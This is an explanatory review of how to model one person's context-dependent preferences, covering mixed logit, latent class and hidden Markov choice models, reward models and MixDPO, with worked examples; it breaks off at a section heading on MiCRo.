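# Modelling one user's context-dependent preferences: distinct profiles, continuous conditioning and clarifying questions

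## What it means for one person's preferences to vary

A preference model is a statistical model that predicts which of several options a person will choose. Economists have built such models for decades to forecast which road drivers will take or how much households would pay to protect a wetland. Developers of AI assistants now build them too, because they need to predict which replies people will like best in order to get a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, to write them. Economists usually give each person in the model one fixed set of preferences. AI developers often simplify further and fit a single set for everybody.

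People do not keep to one set of preferences. Someone revising for an exam may want a long explanation with worked steps, but want only two lines from the same assistant at the office. A system that has stored "this user likes detail" will give too much detail at the office, and one that has stored an average of the two preferences may be wrong in both settings. A choice occasion is a moment when a person picks among options or compares two replies. Its context is the observable situation: the task, audience, place and time. A profile is a set of preferences that a person may hold in some contexts but not in others.

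### Between people and within one person

Preferences differ most visibly from one person to the next. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026) had 20 people judge the same 600 pairs of AI-generated phone screens. Two participants picked the same screen 62.4% of the time on average, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Participants differed over light or dark colours, and over whether to put readability or polish first. Choice modellers describe such differences with preference weights, which are numbers for how much each feature of an option counts. Between-person variation means these weights differ between people.

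Within-person variation means that one person's weights differ from one choice occasion to another. Krueger, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Bayesian Inference for Mixed Logit Models*, put both kinds into one equation. On occasion t, person n has the weights

β_nt = μ_n + γ_nt

where μ_n is the person's own average and γ_nt is a fresh random deviation on every occasion. The spread of μ across people is the between-person variation, and the spread of γ is the within-person variation. Most applied work sets γ to zero, a habit that Hess and Rose (2009), in *Allowing for intra-respondent variations in coefficients estimated on repeated choice data*, called into question. Several transport researchers have since estimated both spreads. According to Hess and Giergiczny (2015), in *Intra-respondent heterogeneity in a stated choice survey on wetland conservation in Belarus*, adding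 γ improved the fit in that work, though most of the variation still lay between people.

The equation does not specify why γ would differ from zero. The reason matters for an assistant, which should respond differently to random inconsistency, dependence on context and lasting change.

Random inconsistency means that the same person answers the same question differently in the same situation. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured this directly. Ten people compared pairs of chatbot replies to their own past questions, then did so again three days later without seeing their first answers. They favoured the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one reply much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. Ten people are too few to give precise figures, but it is plausible that weak preferences flip more often. Ghafouri,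 Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a more extreme case in an existing dataset, where one person rated an identical exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. They argue that in this case there was no preference to measure.

A person whose preferences depend on context would tend to answer the same way again in the same situation, and differently in another. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives the example of a user who casually explores a topic at one time and has a critical decision to make at another. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on how assistants should talk and act. In most of them, the better style depended on the request, the situation or what the user already knew.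 In one experiment, a wordy restaurant recommendation made people more comfortable with their decision when dining with friends, but not when dining alone. In another, people who could set a chatbot's style themselves asked for the most empathy in conversations about wellbeing and the least in coding. These group results show that situations matter, but observing one person switch back and forth would be stronger evidence that an individual's preferences vary with context.

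They also don't establish how common switching is. Li and colleagues also built a test for assistants around four simulated users with 14 preferences each, such as how much detail they want and when the assistant must ask before acting. Of these 56 preferences, 18 differ between work and personal life. But the users are anonymised characters from two television comedies, so the figure reflects the scripts and, where the scripts had no evidence, the researchers' own choices.

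When a person's preferences change lastingly, they do not return to what they were. Gârbacea gives the example of a novice who gains expertise and comes to want different explanations. Li and colleagues include sudden changes in their simulated users' lives, in which something the assistant does turns out badly and the user wants it to behave differently from then on.

Hess and Giergiczny suggest separating these causes by looking at a series of choices, where learning and fatigue should appear as trends and uncertainty as fluctuation without a trend. They interviewed Belarusians, who each made 16 choices about a wetland. Finding no trend, they interpreted the variation as uncertainty. When context causes the variation, the old choices return with the old situation, but this is hard to see in a short record. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a test of assistants on long user histories, treats isolated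 contradictions as noise and repeated ones as a possible shift in what the user wants. This is a sensible default, but three weeks of exam revision would also produce repeated choices of long replies, which would stop when the exams ended. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists separating passing from enduring preferences as an open problem in personalisation.

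### Three meanings of "context"

The word "context" has different meanings in neighbouring fields. In *Understanding and Using Context* (2001), the computer scientist Anind Dey defined it as any information that can characterise the situation of an entity, such as a person. Dey rejected earlier definitions that listed particular aspects (where you are, who you are with, what is nearby) because the important aspects change from one situation to the next. Dey's definition is the one that fits the user with an exam and an office job.

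Psychologists and economists often use "context effects" to mean the effects of the other options on offer (the menu). Ghafouri and colleagues cite experiments in which irrelevant alternatives, or merely the order of presentation, changed what people chose. For example, someone might prefer a medium reply to a short one only when a very long one is also offered, even though nothing about the situation has changed.

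Engineers use "context" to mean the text in a language model's input: instructions, the conversation so far and stored notes about the user. The histories in *PersonaMem-v3* average about 400,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. This text may hint at the user's situation, as when a user writes "draft this for my manager", but even a long input may not show whether the user is at work. From here on, "context" on its own means the situation.

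### Utility, weights and the logit formula

Economists express how good an option is for a person as a single number, its utility. In the simplest version each feature of the option has a weight, and the utility is the weighted sum β·x, where x lists the features (length, formality, number of examples) and β lists the weights. A positive weight on length means that longer is better. People do not always pick the option with the higher sum, so the model adds a random term to each utility. If those terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, the result is the logit model. For two options a and b it reads

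P(a over b) = σ(β·(x_a − x_b)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability: 0 becomes 50%, 2 becomes 88.1% and −2 becomes 11.9%.

The formula uses only the differences between the two replies, so a feature they share drops out, and adding the same amount to both utilities changes nothing. The size of a weight is relative to the random term. A large weight means that the person chooses consistently, but a weight near zero could mean that they are either indifferent or erratic.

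In the retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the ten participants gave the same answer 68% of the time. Someone with fixed preferences could do the same. If a person's weights never change and they pick one of two replies with a probability of 80%, they will give the same answer twice with a probability of 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. The participants' comparisons were surely not all alike, but the calculation shows that people can reverse about a third of their choices without any change in their preferences.

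If each option has its own score, not one calculated from features, the two-option formula is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard tool for ranking items from pairwise comparisons. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) writes it as the same logistic function of a difference in scores, and *Improving pairwise comparison models using Empirical Bayes shrinkage* (2018) classes it as a special case of the logit model for any number of options. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects arguments that lead to the model, including an axiom about rational choice and the principle of maximum entropy. These arguments help to explain why the model is so widely used, but they are not evidence that people choose this way.

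### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model scores the replies of a language model, and developers train it on human comparisons. A person reads two replies to the same request and marks the better one. The reward model, usually a large neural network, gives each reply a score r that depends on the request q and the reply, and the predicted probability that the person prefers a to b is

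P(a over b) = σ(r(q, a) − r(q, b)).

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) derives the training rule, which is to minimise the average, over all comparisons, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the reply the person chose. Each training step raises the score of the preferred reply relative to the other. Developers then adjust the language model to write replies with high scores, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

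The formula has no term for the person who made the comparison. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* lists this among the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model that often fail in practice. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the standard method as treating disagreement among raters as noise around one fixed preference function. The formula does include the request, so a reward model can learn that people want long answers to questions about thermodynamics and short ones to questions about meeting times. But it cannot learn differences that depend on something missing from the text of the request, such as whether the person asking about thermodynamics is a student with a free evening or an engineer with a client on the phone.

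Some reward models use explicit weights, as economists' models do. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* scores two replies on about a dozen features, including the relevance of remembered facts and unwarranted personal assumptions, and fits a logit to the differences. The fitted model applies the same weights to everyone. It correctly predicted 72.8% of clear preferences among people whose choices were not used in the fitting.

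The mixed logit is one of two extensions of the logit that let the weights vary. *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* (McFadden and Train, 2000) defines it as a model that gives the weights a probability distribution and averages the logit formula over that distribution. In repeated-choice data, which contain several choices from each identified person, the usual version draws the weights once per person, so they differ between people but stay the same across each person's choices.

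A latent class model allows only a few possible sets of weights, and the analyst does not observe which set applies. Greene and Hensher (2002), in *A Latent Class Model for Discrete Choice Analysis*, treat the class as a property of the person, so a model of one person with several profiles has to treat it as a property of the choice occasion instead.

### A user who wants both long and short replies

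Suppose a user compares two replies that differ only in length, coded as 1 for the long reply and 0 for the short one. The user's weight on length is +2 when they are studying and −2 when they are at work, and half of their requests come from each context.

| Context | Weight on length | User picks the long reply | A single logit predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying | +2 | 88.1% | 50% |
| At work | −2 | 11.9% | 50% |

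Over all requests, the user picks the long reply exactly half the time. A single logit therefore fits a weight of 0 and always predicts 50%, which is wrong in both contexts. Log loss measures this error as the average negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the user's actual choice. It is 0.693 for the single logit and 0.365 for a model that uses the context. The remaining 0.365 comes from the user's own inconsistency, and no model can remove it without further information that helps predict the choice.

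A user who does not care about length would produce the same total, and so would one whose weight was +2 until June and has been −2 since. Only a record of the contexts, or of the order of the choices, can distinguish these two from the user who switches between desk and office. *EXACT* (2026) treats a more general case, in which one fixed user's requests come from several hidden topics, and compares an estimate pooled over all requests with an estimate from the relevant topic. Pooling pulls the estimate towards a middle value that may match none of the topics, as the weight of 0 matches neither studying nor work.

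There are four views of how to handle such a user. The first is that the user has a single stable profile and any variation is noise. The second is that the user has a few distinct profiles, in this case one for studying and one for work. The third is that the weights on the user's preferences vary continuously with context, so revising for an exam in a quiet hour at the office may fall somewhere in between. The fourth is that the system should ask the user. The choice among these views depends partly on statistics, namely whether separate profiles can emerge from a person's choices alone, and whether distinct profiles or continuous weights predict those choices better. It also depends on whether assistants can tell which preference applies at a given moment, and on which profile a system should serve when two conflict.

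## The view that one stable profile per person is enough

People can reverse many of their choices without any change in their preferences, so supporters of the one-profile view attribute several sets of preferences to a person only if doing so improves prediction.

They also have a theoretical argument for assuming that a person's tastes are stable. Krueger and colleagues cite George Stigler and Gary Becker, who proposed in 1977 that economists should explain changes in behaviour by changes in people's circumstances, such as prices and incomes, and not by changes in taste. Someone who wants two lines at the office and two pages at home may value information just as much in both places, and dislike spending time just as much, but have less time to spare at the office. The weight on length changes sign between the two places, but the weights on what the user learns and on what they give up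 to read it stay the same. Other researchers argue instead that people construct their preferences at the moment of choice or discover them through experience.

Stigler and Becker's argument is hard to refute because a clever analyst can find a stable preference behind almost any reversal. But it helps an assistant only a little, because the assistant still has to find out that the user is short of time. A narrower, practical claim is that a model with one set of weights per person can treat the remaining variation as noise without losing anything. Econometricians have tested this claim by letting the weights also vary within each person and checking what improves.

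### The two-level mixed logit

The model takes the earlier equation β_nt = μ_n + γ_nt, a person's own average plus a fresh deviation, and gives each part a distribution, usually a normal one:

μ_n ~ N(ζ, Σ_B) and γ_nt ~ N(0, Σ_W)

Here ζ is the population's average weights. The covariance matrix Σ_B describes how much the weights vary between people and which weights vary together, and Σ_W describes the same variation across one person's choice occasions. Setting Σ_W to zero gives the standard mixed logit for repeated-choice data, in which each person has one stable profile.

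To estimate ζ, Σ_B and Σ_W, an analyst looks for the values that make the observed choices most probable. For a person who made the choices y_n1 to y_nT, that probability is

L_n = ∫ [ ∏_t ∫ P(y_nt | μ_n + γ_nt) f(γ_nt | Σ_W) dγ_nt ] f(μ_n | ζ, Σ_B) dμ_n

where P is the logit probability and f is the normal density. The inner integral averages the probability of one choice over every deviation that could have occurred on that occasion. The product then combines the T occasions, and the outer integral averages the result over every set of average weights that the person could have.

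The inner integral sits inside the product because the deviation is new for each choice, whereas all of a person's choices share the same μ_n. An analyst can tell the two layers apart because the shared μ_n makes a person's choices resemble one another and the deviations do not. With only one choice per person, the analyst could estimate at most the sum of Σ_B and Σ_W. Separating them is difficult even with several choices per person, and Hess and Train (2011) examined how well it works in samples of limited size in *Recovery of inter- and intra-personal heterogeneity using mixed logit models*.

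### Estimation by simulation and by hierarchical Bayes

The integrals have no exact solution. Maximum simulated likelihood replaces them with averages over random draws, taking D draws of μ for each person and R draws of γ for each choice:

L_n ≈ (1/D) Σ_d ∏_t (1/R) Σ_r P(y_nt | μ_nd + γ_nt,r)

A search routine then adjusts ζ, Σ_B and Σ_W until the sum of the logarithms of L_n stops rising. This is slow because the draws are nested. Krueger and colleagues took 200 draws at each level, so evaluating the formula once for 1,000 people with 16 choices each requires 640 million logit probabilities, compared with 3.2 million for the standard model.

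Becker, Danaf and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian estimator for Logit Mixtures with inter- and intra-consumer heterogeneity*, proposed a hierarchical Bayes method, which treats every unknown weight as a quantity to draw at random from its plausible values. The computer repeats a cycle of five steps:

1. Draw the population's average weights, given the current values for each person.
2. Draw the between-person covariance, given how far people lie from the population average.
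3. Draw the within-person covariance, given how far each occasion's weights lie from that person's average.
4. Draw each person's average weights from a distribution centred on a compromise between the population average and the mean of that person's occasions.
5. For each occasion, propose a small random change to the weights. The change is more likely to go through if the new weights explain the choice better and stay close to the person's average.

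Only the last step uses the choices directly, and the information in them passes upwards from there. After enough cycles, the draws settle into values that the data support. Becker and colleagues ran 400,000 cycles and discarded the first 150,000. On simulated data from 500 people, their method took 134 minutes and estimated the within-person standard deviation at 0.493, close to the true 0.5. Maximum simulated likelihood with 1,000 draws at each level took 2,246 minutes and estimated it at 0.421. Krueger and colleagues later removed most of the speed difference with better programming.

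### Evidence that the second layer is real

Hess and Rose estimated the two-level model on a survey in which people chose between hypothetical routes, and it performed better than the standard mixed logit. This is only weak evidence against strictly constant weights, because the standard model is a special case of the two-level one. The two-level model can therefore always fit the estimation data at least as well, and it will usually fit slightly better.

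Becker and colleagues showed what can go wrong when an analyst leaves out the second layer. They simulated 2,000 car buyers, each of whom chose eight times among three cars, with the option of rejecting all three. The weights each buyer gave to size and electric drive varied from one choice to the next. In the scenario with high within-person variation, these weights varied twice as much within a buyer as between buyers.

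The standard model then estimated the average weight on size at 2.24, when the true value was 2.49. It overestimated the differences between buyers in their weight on electric drive by 13%, which means it counted some of each buyer's own variation as differences between buyers. It underestimated the differences in their weight on size by 10%. Its estimate of the average weight on dark paint was 5% too low, even though each buyer's weight on dark paint never changed. The two-level model reduced the errors in the average weights on size and dark paint to about 1%.

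The typical estimated scale of the random noise term also rose, from 0.59 in the scenario without within-person variation to 0.87 in the one with high variation, although the true scale was the same in both. As the one-profile view predicts, variation that the model could not represent appeared as noise.

Becker and colleagues studied real behaviour using GPS records of 10,202 trips by 357 people in Basel, made by car, public transport, bicycle or on foot. The second layer improved the log-likelihood by 401 points for one extra parameter, a very large gain. The importance of travel time varied as much between one person's trips as between people, with standard deviations of 0.82 for both on a logarithmic scale. On a trip one standard deviation above a person's average, time would matter about 2.3 times as much as usual. The median value of an hour's travel was 8.11 Swiss francs in the standard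 model and 13.87 in the two-level model. A planner who used the lower value might reject a rail line that would be worth building at the higher one.

These results rule out the strict version of the one-profile view, in which a person's weights never change. They matter most for estimating a population's average weights, whereas an assistant has to predict what one known user will prefer next.

### No better at predicting a known person's next choice

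Becker and colleagues also had both models predict eight new choices by each simulated buyer, and recorded the average probability each model gave to the option the buyer chose. With high within-person variation, this was 0.535 for the standard model and 0.540 for the two-level model. The gap became noticeable only in an extra scenario where the weights varied ten times as much within a buyer as between buyers, with 0.330 for the standard model and 0.366 for the two-level model. On the Basel trips, the standard model scored 0.503 and the two-level model 0.604, but the two-level model predicted each trip using weights estimated from that same trip, so its score doesn't measure how well it forecasts.

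Krueger and colleagues examined prediction more closely. Their simulated people chose between five options with four features, and a third of the variance in the weight of each feature was within-person. The researchers generated 30 data sets for each of the eight combinations of sample size (250 or 1,000 people), choices per person (8 or 16) and correlation between the weights (low or high). They could measure how far each model's predictions were from the true choice probabilities, which they knew because they had created the people.

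For new choices by people already in the data, the second layer made no difference. In all eight combinations the average errors of the two models were within about 1.3% of each other, which is less than the uncertainty in the averages. More data on each person helped much more. In the standard model, going from 8 choices to 16 cut the error by 14% to 19%.

The two-level model did help with people whose data were not used to fit the models. It cut the error by between 5% and 44%, with the biggest improvements in the largest data sets. But even the standard model's predicted probabilities were off by less than 0.7 percentage points on average. The improvement matters for forecasting the market share of a new train service, but less for an assistant that has a user's history.

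*Online Discrete Choice Models* (2019) proposed the two-level model for apps that offer each user a personalised menu. The model has weights for the population, the individual and the particular menu. Krüger, Bierlaire and Daziano (2020), in *On the usefulness of mixed logit models*, tested it for recommendation systems using simulated and real data. It did not significantly improve predictions of individuals' choices, even when within-person variation was high and each person had made many choices. Krueger, Bierlaire and colleagues (2021) reached the same conclusion in *Evaluating the predictive abilities of mixed logit models*. The two-level model took at least ten times as long to estimate according to the 2020 report, and at least seven times as long according to the 2021 article.

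Computing time is the weaker of the two arguments for a single profile, because a faster algorithm can remove the extra time but can't make the predictions more accurate. In the earlier simulations, the two-level model took seven to nine times as long as the standard model with the sampling method. With variational Bayes, which looks for the closest simple approximation to the answer, it took 9 to 14 minutes, compared with 6 to 26 minutes for the standard model with sampling. *Model fit vs prediction performance* (2025) cites several other studies in which random weights improved fit but not prediction.

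### Why a random deviation adds so little

Krueger and colleagues attribute the missing gain to shrinkage. With few choices per person, the estimate of someone's average weights is too close to the population average, and this bias persisted even with 16 choices. But the standard model has the same bias, so shrinkage cannot fully explain why the two models tie. A small example shows another reason.

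Suppose a person's average weight on some feature is 1, but on each occasion it shifts by +2 or −2 with equal probability, so the weight is either 3 or −1. If one reply has one unit more of the feature than the other, the person picks it with a probability of 95.3% in the first case and 26.9% in the second. Nobody can tell in advance which case will apply, so the best prediction is the average, 61.1%. A plain logit with a fixed weight of 0.45 gives the same figure.

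| Difference in the feature | If the weight is 3 | If the weight is −1 | Average of the two | Plain logit, weight 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.818 | 0.378 | 0.598 | 0.556 |
| 1 | 0.953 | 0.269 | 0.611 | 0.611 |
| 2 | 0.998 | 0.119 | 0.558 | 0.711 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.018 | 0.509 | 0.858 |

At a difference of 1, the only effect of the extra variation is to reduce the apparent weight from 1 to 0.45. If the feature has only two levels, such as long and short, 1 is the only difference that can occur, and no number of choices by this person would distinguish the two models. The person's history doesn't help either, because it improves the estimate of the average weight, but each deviation is independent of all the earlier ones.

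The models do make different predictions when the size of the difference between options varies. At twice the difference, the plain logit predicts 71.1%, but the true figure is 55.8%. At four times, the plain logit gives one option a high probability, while the person's choices are close to 50/50 because the sign of the weight now determines almost every choice. The two-level model can therefore describe someone who becomes less predictable as the options move further apart, which a logit with fixed weights cannot do. Analysts need comparisons with a wide range of differences and large deviations to benefit from this, which may be why Becker and colleagues saw a clear gain only in their most extreme scenario.

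The usual normal distribution would also describe this person badly, because it puts most deviations near zero and this person's deviations are never near zero. *Logit mixture with inter and intra-consumer heterogeneity and flexible mixing distributions* (2020) criticises the estimator of Becker and colleagues for relying on strong assumptions of this kind.

### Random preference strength in language models

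Mixed logit has recently entered the training of language models. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, combine it with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly on human comparisons. In DPO, a reply's reward r is the logarithm of a ratio: the probability that the model in training would write the reply, divided by the probability that a frozen earlier copy would. The predicted probability that a person prefers reply a to reply b is

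P(a over b) = σ(s · (r(q, a) − r(q, b)))

where q is the request and s is the strength of the preference. A high s means that a small difference in reward decides the matter. Standard DPO fixes s, often at 0.1, for every comparison. MixDPO draws it from a distribution and minimises the average over all comparisons of

−log E_s[ σ(s · (r(q, a) − r(q, b))) ]

where a is the reply the person preferred and E_s is the average over possible strengths. Training adjusts the distribution of s together with the language model. One version uses a lognormal distribution and approximates the average with 16 random draws, which adds about 2% to the training time. The other uses a gamma distribution, for which the average has an exact formula, and adds about 10%.

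Imai and colleagues trained two small models, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-1B, on three sets of human comparisons. PRISM and Community Alignment come from varied groups of more than 1,500 and more than 3,000 people. Anthropic HH comes from about 115 crowd workers who judged helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4-Turbo then compared each trained model's replies with those of a version not yet trained on the human comparisons. The figures are the percentage of times the trained model won.

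| Data | Model | DPO | MixDPO, lognormal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Pythia | 51.1 | 59.6 | 62.3 |
| PRISM | Llama | 65.0 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| Community Alignment | Pythia | 35.9 | 41.2 | 47.6 |
| Community Alignment | Llama | 70.7 | 70.8 | 67.5 |
| Anthropic HH | Pythia | 69.3 | 71.7 | 58.2 |
| Anthropic HH | Llama | 71.6 | 73.8 | 54.9 |

The lognormal version did at least as well as DPO throughout, while the gamma version gained most on PRISM and lost badly on Anthropic HH. These results are not very stable, because the paper's appendix lists different win rates for the same settings. In the appendix, the gamma version's gain with Pythia on PRISM falls from 11.2 points to 5.3, and the lognormal version with Pythia loses to DPO on Anthropic HH. A lognormal distribution fixed in advance also beat the learned one with Pythia on PRISM, by 63.5% to 61.0%. Some of the benefit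 may therefore come from having a spread of strengths rather than from learning how strongly people feel.

Imai and colleagues interpret s as a property of the rater, but the formula draws a new value for each comparison and does not link comparisons made by the same person. For a user whose preferences depend on context, this means the method cannot separate variation within that person from variation between people. It also keeps no profile of any individual.

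The other gap is that s follows a lognormal or gamma distribution and is therefore always positive, so the reply with the higher reward always has a better than even chance of being preferred. The user described earlier wants long replies when studying and short ones at work. If the request is worded identically in both settings, one of the two replies has the higher reward, and no positive s can make the other the more likely choice. To match the overall rate of 50%, training would have to give the two replies equal rewards, just as the single logit arrived at a weight of zero. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model variation in the strength of preferences and not in their direction. MixDPO therefore assumes that the direction of preference is the same for all users, while the one-profile view assumes only that it is fixed for each person.

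### A deviation that nothing predicts

Critics of the one-profile view can accept all the results on prediction but dispute the conclusions drawn from them. In the two-level model, a person's deviation from their average is unrelated to anything an analyst could observe, so estimating its spread shows how often the person departs from that average but doesn't help predict when they will.

In the example with weights 3 and −1, the plain logit and the two-level model both have a log loss of 0.668 at a difference of 1. The loss would fall to 0.387 if the analyst could see before each choice whether the deviation was +2 or −2. At a difference of 2, the loss is 0.739 for the plain logit, 0.686 for the two-level model and 0.191 when the sign is known. In this example, knowing the direction of the deviation reduces the loss far more than knowing only that the weight varies. Krueger and colleagues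 tested only the benefit of knowing that the weight varies.

Seemingly random variation may also come from context that nobody recorded. Becker and colleagues note that GPS traces carry little information about a trip's circumstances. In such data, a traveller who hurries to work and dawdles with friends would seem erratic. Context-aware mixed logits address this by making part of the deviation depend on observed circumstances.

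There is still a good argument for a single profile, because dividing a user's choices by context leaves less data for each estimate. Dividing 16 choices evenly between study and work leaves eight for each, and in simulations by Krueger and colleagues the standard model's error was 17% to 23% higher with 8 choices than with 16. Whether separate profiles are more accurate despite this depends on how much the weights differ between contexts. Suppose a user always chooses between a long and a short reply, with half the choices made in each context. If the weight on length is 1.2 at home and 0.8 at work, the standard large-sample formula for the precision of a logit implies that one pooled estimate will be closer to the truth, on average, until the record reaches about 125 choices. If the weights are +2 and −2, separate estimates become more accurate within a handful of choices.

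## The view that a person has a few distinct profiles

Supporters of distinct profiles think many people are like the user whose weight on length is +2 when studying and −2 at work. In their view, a person has a few stable sets of weights, each choice comes from one of them, and a system mainly has to work out which one is active. Profiles recur, unlike the random deviations in the two-level mixed logit, so what a system learns about the study profile in March still applies in May.

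### The latent class likelihood

A latent class model has C profiles with weights β_1 to β_C. The analyst first has to decide which choices share a profile. Call such a set of choices a unit: it could be everything one person chose, or everything chosen in one conversation. If profile c is active throughout unit u, the probability of the unit's choices is a product of logit probabilities:

P_u(c) = ∏_t P(y_ut | β_c)

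Since the profile is unknown, the likelihood of the unit averages this over all the profiles:

L_u = Σ_c π_c · P_u(c)

Here π_c is the share of units in which profile c is active. The analyst looks for the weights and shares that maximise the sum of ln L_u. The shares can also depend on observed facts about the unit, z_u, through another logit formula:

π_c(z_u) = exp(θ_c·z_u) / Σ_k exp(θ_k·z_u)

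The sum over C profiles replaces the mixed logit's integral, so the analyst doesn't have to use random draws or assume that the weights follow a bell curve.

Greene and Hensher fitted this model to 274 New Zealand drivers, who each chose 16 times among three hypothetical roads. They settled on three classes of driver. The largest, with 41% of drivers, cared mostly about money and would pay 1.26 New Zealand dollars to save an hour on a two-lane road. Another 27% would pay 7.33 dollars. Their weights also imply that they would pay about 42 cents to reduce the share of the journey spent with another vehicle close behind by one percentage point. The remaining 32% strongly favoured four-lane roads.

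### Fitting the profiles by expectation-maximisation

Maximising this likelihood directly is numerically difficult. If the analyst knew which profile produced each unit, the task would be easy, because it would only take one ordinary logit per profile. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm replaces the missing knowledge with probabilities and improves them in rounds. Pacifico and Yoo, in *lclogit*, set out the steps:

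1. Split the units at random into C groups, fit a logit to each group, and start with equal shares.
2. For each unit, calculate the probability that each profile was active, given the unit's choices and the current estimates.
3. Refit the logit for each profile on all the choices, weighting each unit by its probability for that profile.
4. Set each profile's new share to the average of its probabilities across units.
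5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the likelihood almost stops rising.

Step 2 is Bayes' rule, and its result is the posterior profile probability:

h_u(c) = π_c · P_u(c) / Σ_k π_k · P_u(k)

The algorithm is stable, but it may stop at a local maximum, a solution that no small change can improve even though a better one exists elsewhere. Greene and Hensher found that good starting values were crucial, so analysts often run the algorithm from several random splits and keep the best result.

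Pacifico and Yoo demonstrate the method on 100 electricity customers who chose among four suppliers up to 12 times each. With five classes, the posterior probability of a customer's most likely class averaged 0.96, so 12 or fewer choices were usually enough to identify the class. The lowest value for any customer was 0.59. In one class, using that class's own weights instead of averaging over all the classes raised the mean probability the model gave to the chosen supplier from 46% to 76%. The model was fitted to these same choices, so the figures overstate how well it would predict new ones.

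### Whether the class belongs to the person, the session or the occasion

The formulas don't determine what unit is assigned to a class. In *lclogit2*, a program for fitting these models (Yoo, 2020), the analyst names a variable that identifies the decision maker, and all choices with the same identifier share a class. If the analyst omits this variable, the program treats every choice as though a different person had made it.

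| The class belongs to | Assumption | A choice helps to predict |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Each person has one profile for good | All the person's later choices |
| The session | The profile stays the same until the session ends | The rest of the session |
| The single occasion | A fresh draw for every choice | No other choice |

With the person as the unit, as in most econometric studies, the classes are kinds of people. A model of one user's study and work profiles needs the session or the occasion as the unit. (Whether the resulting classes are then modes of one person or still kinds of people is a separate problem of recovery.)

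The choice of unit also determines whether context can help predict the profile, because the facts in z_u must stay the same for the whole unit. In Yoo's example, travellers' income and employment status change between choices, so these facts cannot help predict a class that belongs to the traveller. They could still change the weights directly, for example if the model multiplies cost by income. If the unit is the session, the time of day or the app in use can help predict the profile.

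The user with an exam and an office job shows how much depends on this. Suppose that the model has learned both profiles correctly and that half of the sessions are for study. At the start of a session with no known context, the predicted probability of choosing the long reply is 0.5 × 0.881 + 0.5 × 0.119, or 50%. The mixture does no better than the single logit with a weight of 0. If the user then picks a long reply, Bayes' rule gives the study profile a probability of

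0.5 × 0.881 / (0.5 × 0.881 + 0.5 × 0.119) = 0.881

and the probability that the next choice is long becomes 0.881 × 0.881 + 0.119 × 0.119, or 0.790.

| Earlier choices in the session | Probability of the study profile | Probability that the next choice is long |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| One long | 0.881 | 0.790 |
| Two long | 0.982 | 0.867 |
| One long, one short | 0.500 | 0.500 |

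Over many sessions, the average log loss is 0.693 on the first choice, 0.514 on the second and 0.455 on the third. It falls towards 0.365, the loss of a model that knows the context. But if the profile is drawn anew for each choice, the loss stays at 0.693 however many choices the model has seen. The model can still use Bayes' rule to infer that the study profile probably produced the last choice, but this doesn't help it predict the next one. Without context, a mixture therefore improves predictions only when the profile persists from one choice to the next.

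Observed context can help from the first choice. If 90% of sessions during office hours are for work, the model assigns a probability of only 19.5% to a long choice before the user has chosen anything.

### Profiles that persist and switch

Real sessions do not always have clean edges. A student with a part-time job may leave one conversation open all day and use it for both. A hidden Markov model covers this case by letting the profile carry over from one choice to the next with some probability and change otherwise. Let A_kc be the probability of moving from profile k to profile c. Before each choice, the model updates its belief for a possible switch:

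p_t(c) = Σ_k h_(t−1)(k) · A_kc

After the choice, it applies Bayes' rule as before, with p_t(c) in place of the share:

h_t(c) = p_t(c) · P(y_t | β_c) / Σ_k p_t(k) · P(y_t | β_k)

Suppose the user keeps the same profile from one choice to the next with probability s, and both profiles are equally likely at the start. After one long choice, the next one is long with probability 0.5 + 0.290 × (2s − 1). This is 0.790 when s = 1, as in the session model. It falls to 0.732 when s = 0.9 and to 0.5 when s = 0.5, as in the model with a fresh draw each time.

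Allowing for switches makes the model slightly less confident while the profile is stable, but it responds much faster to a change. Suppose a user picks five long replies, then starts work and picks short ones. With s = 0.9, the probability of the study profile falls to 51% after the first short reply and 12% after the second. A model that assumes one profile for the whole conversation still gives the study profile a probability above 99% after two short replies, and the odds return to even only after five.

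*Modeling and Forecasting the Evolution of Preferences over Time* (El Zarwi, Vij and Walker, 2017) applies a model of this kind to travel in Santiago. The data come from four one-week travel diaries, spread over 22 months, from before and after the city redesigned its public transport. The fitted model has four states: drivers, bus users, people who combine bus and metro, and people who combine car and metro. People in different states consider different kinds of transport and differ in their sensitivity to time and cost. The share of people in each state changed markedly with the redesign and then stayed fairly stable. In every state, people were more likely to stay than to move to another.

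These states lasted for months, so they are closer to lasting change than to a user switching profiles twice a day. On a shorter timescale, *Dorsal raphe nucleus controls motivation-state transitions in monkeys* modelled an animal's trial-by-trial decisions to pursue or reject an offer, with different weights in each hidden motivational state. The same mathematics applies at either timescale, but the data must contain several choices between switches.

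### MiCRo: several reward functions and a router

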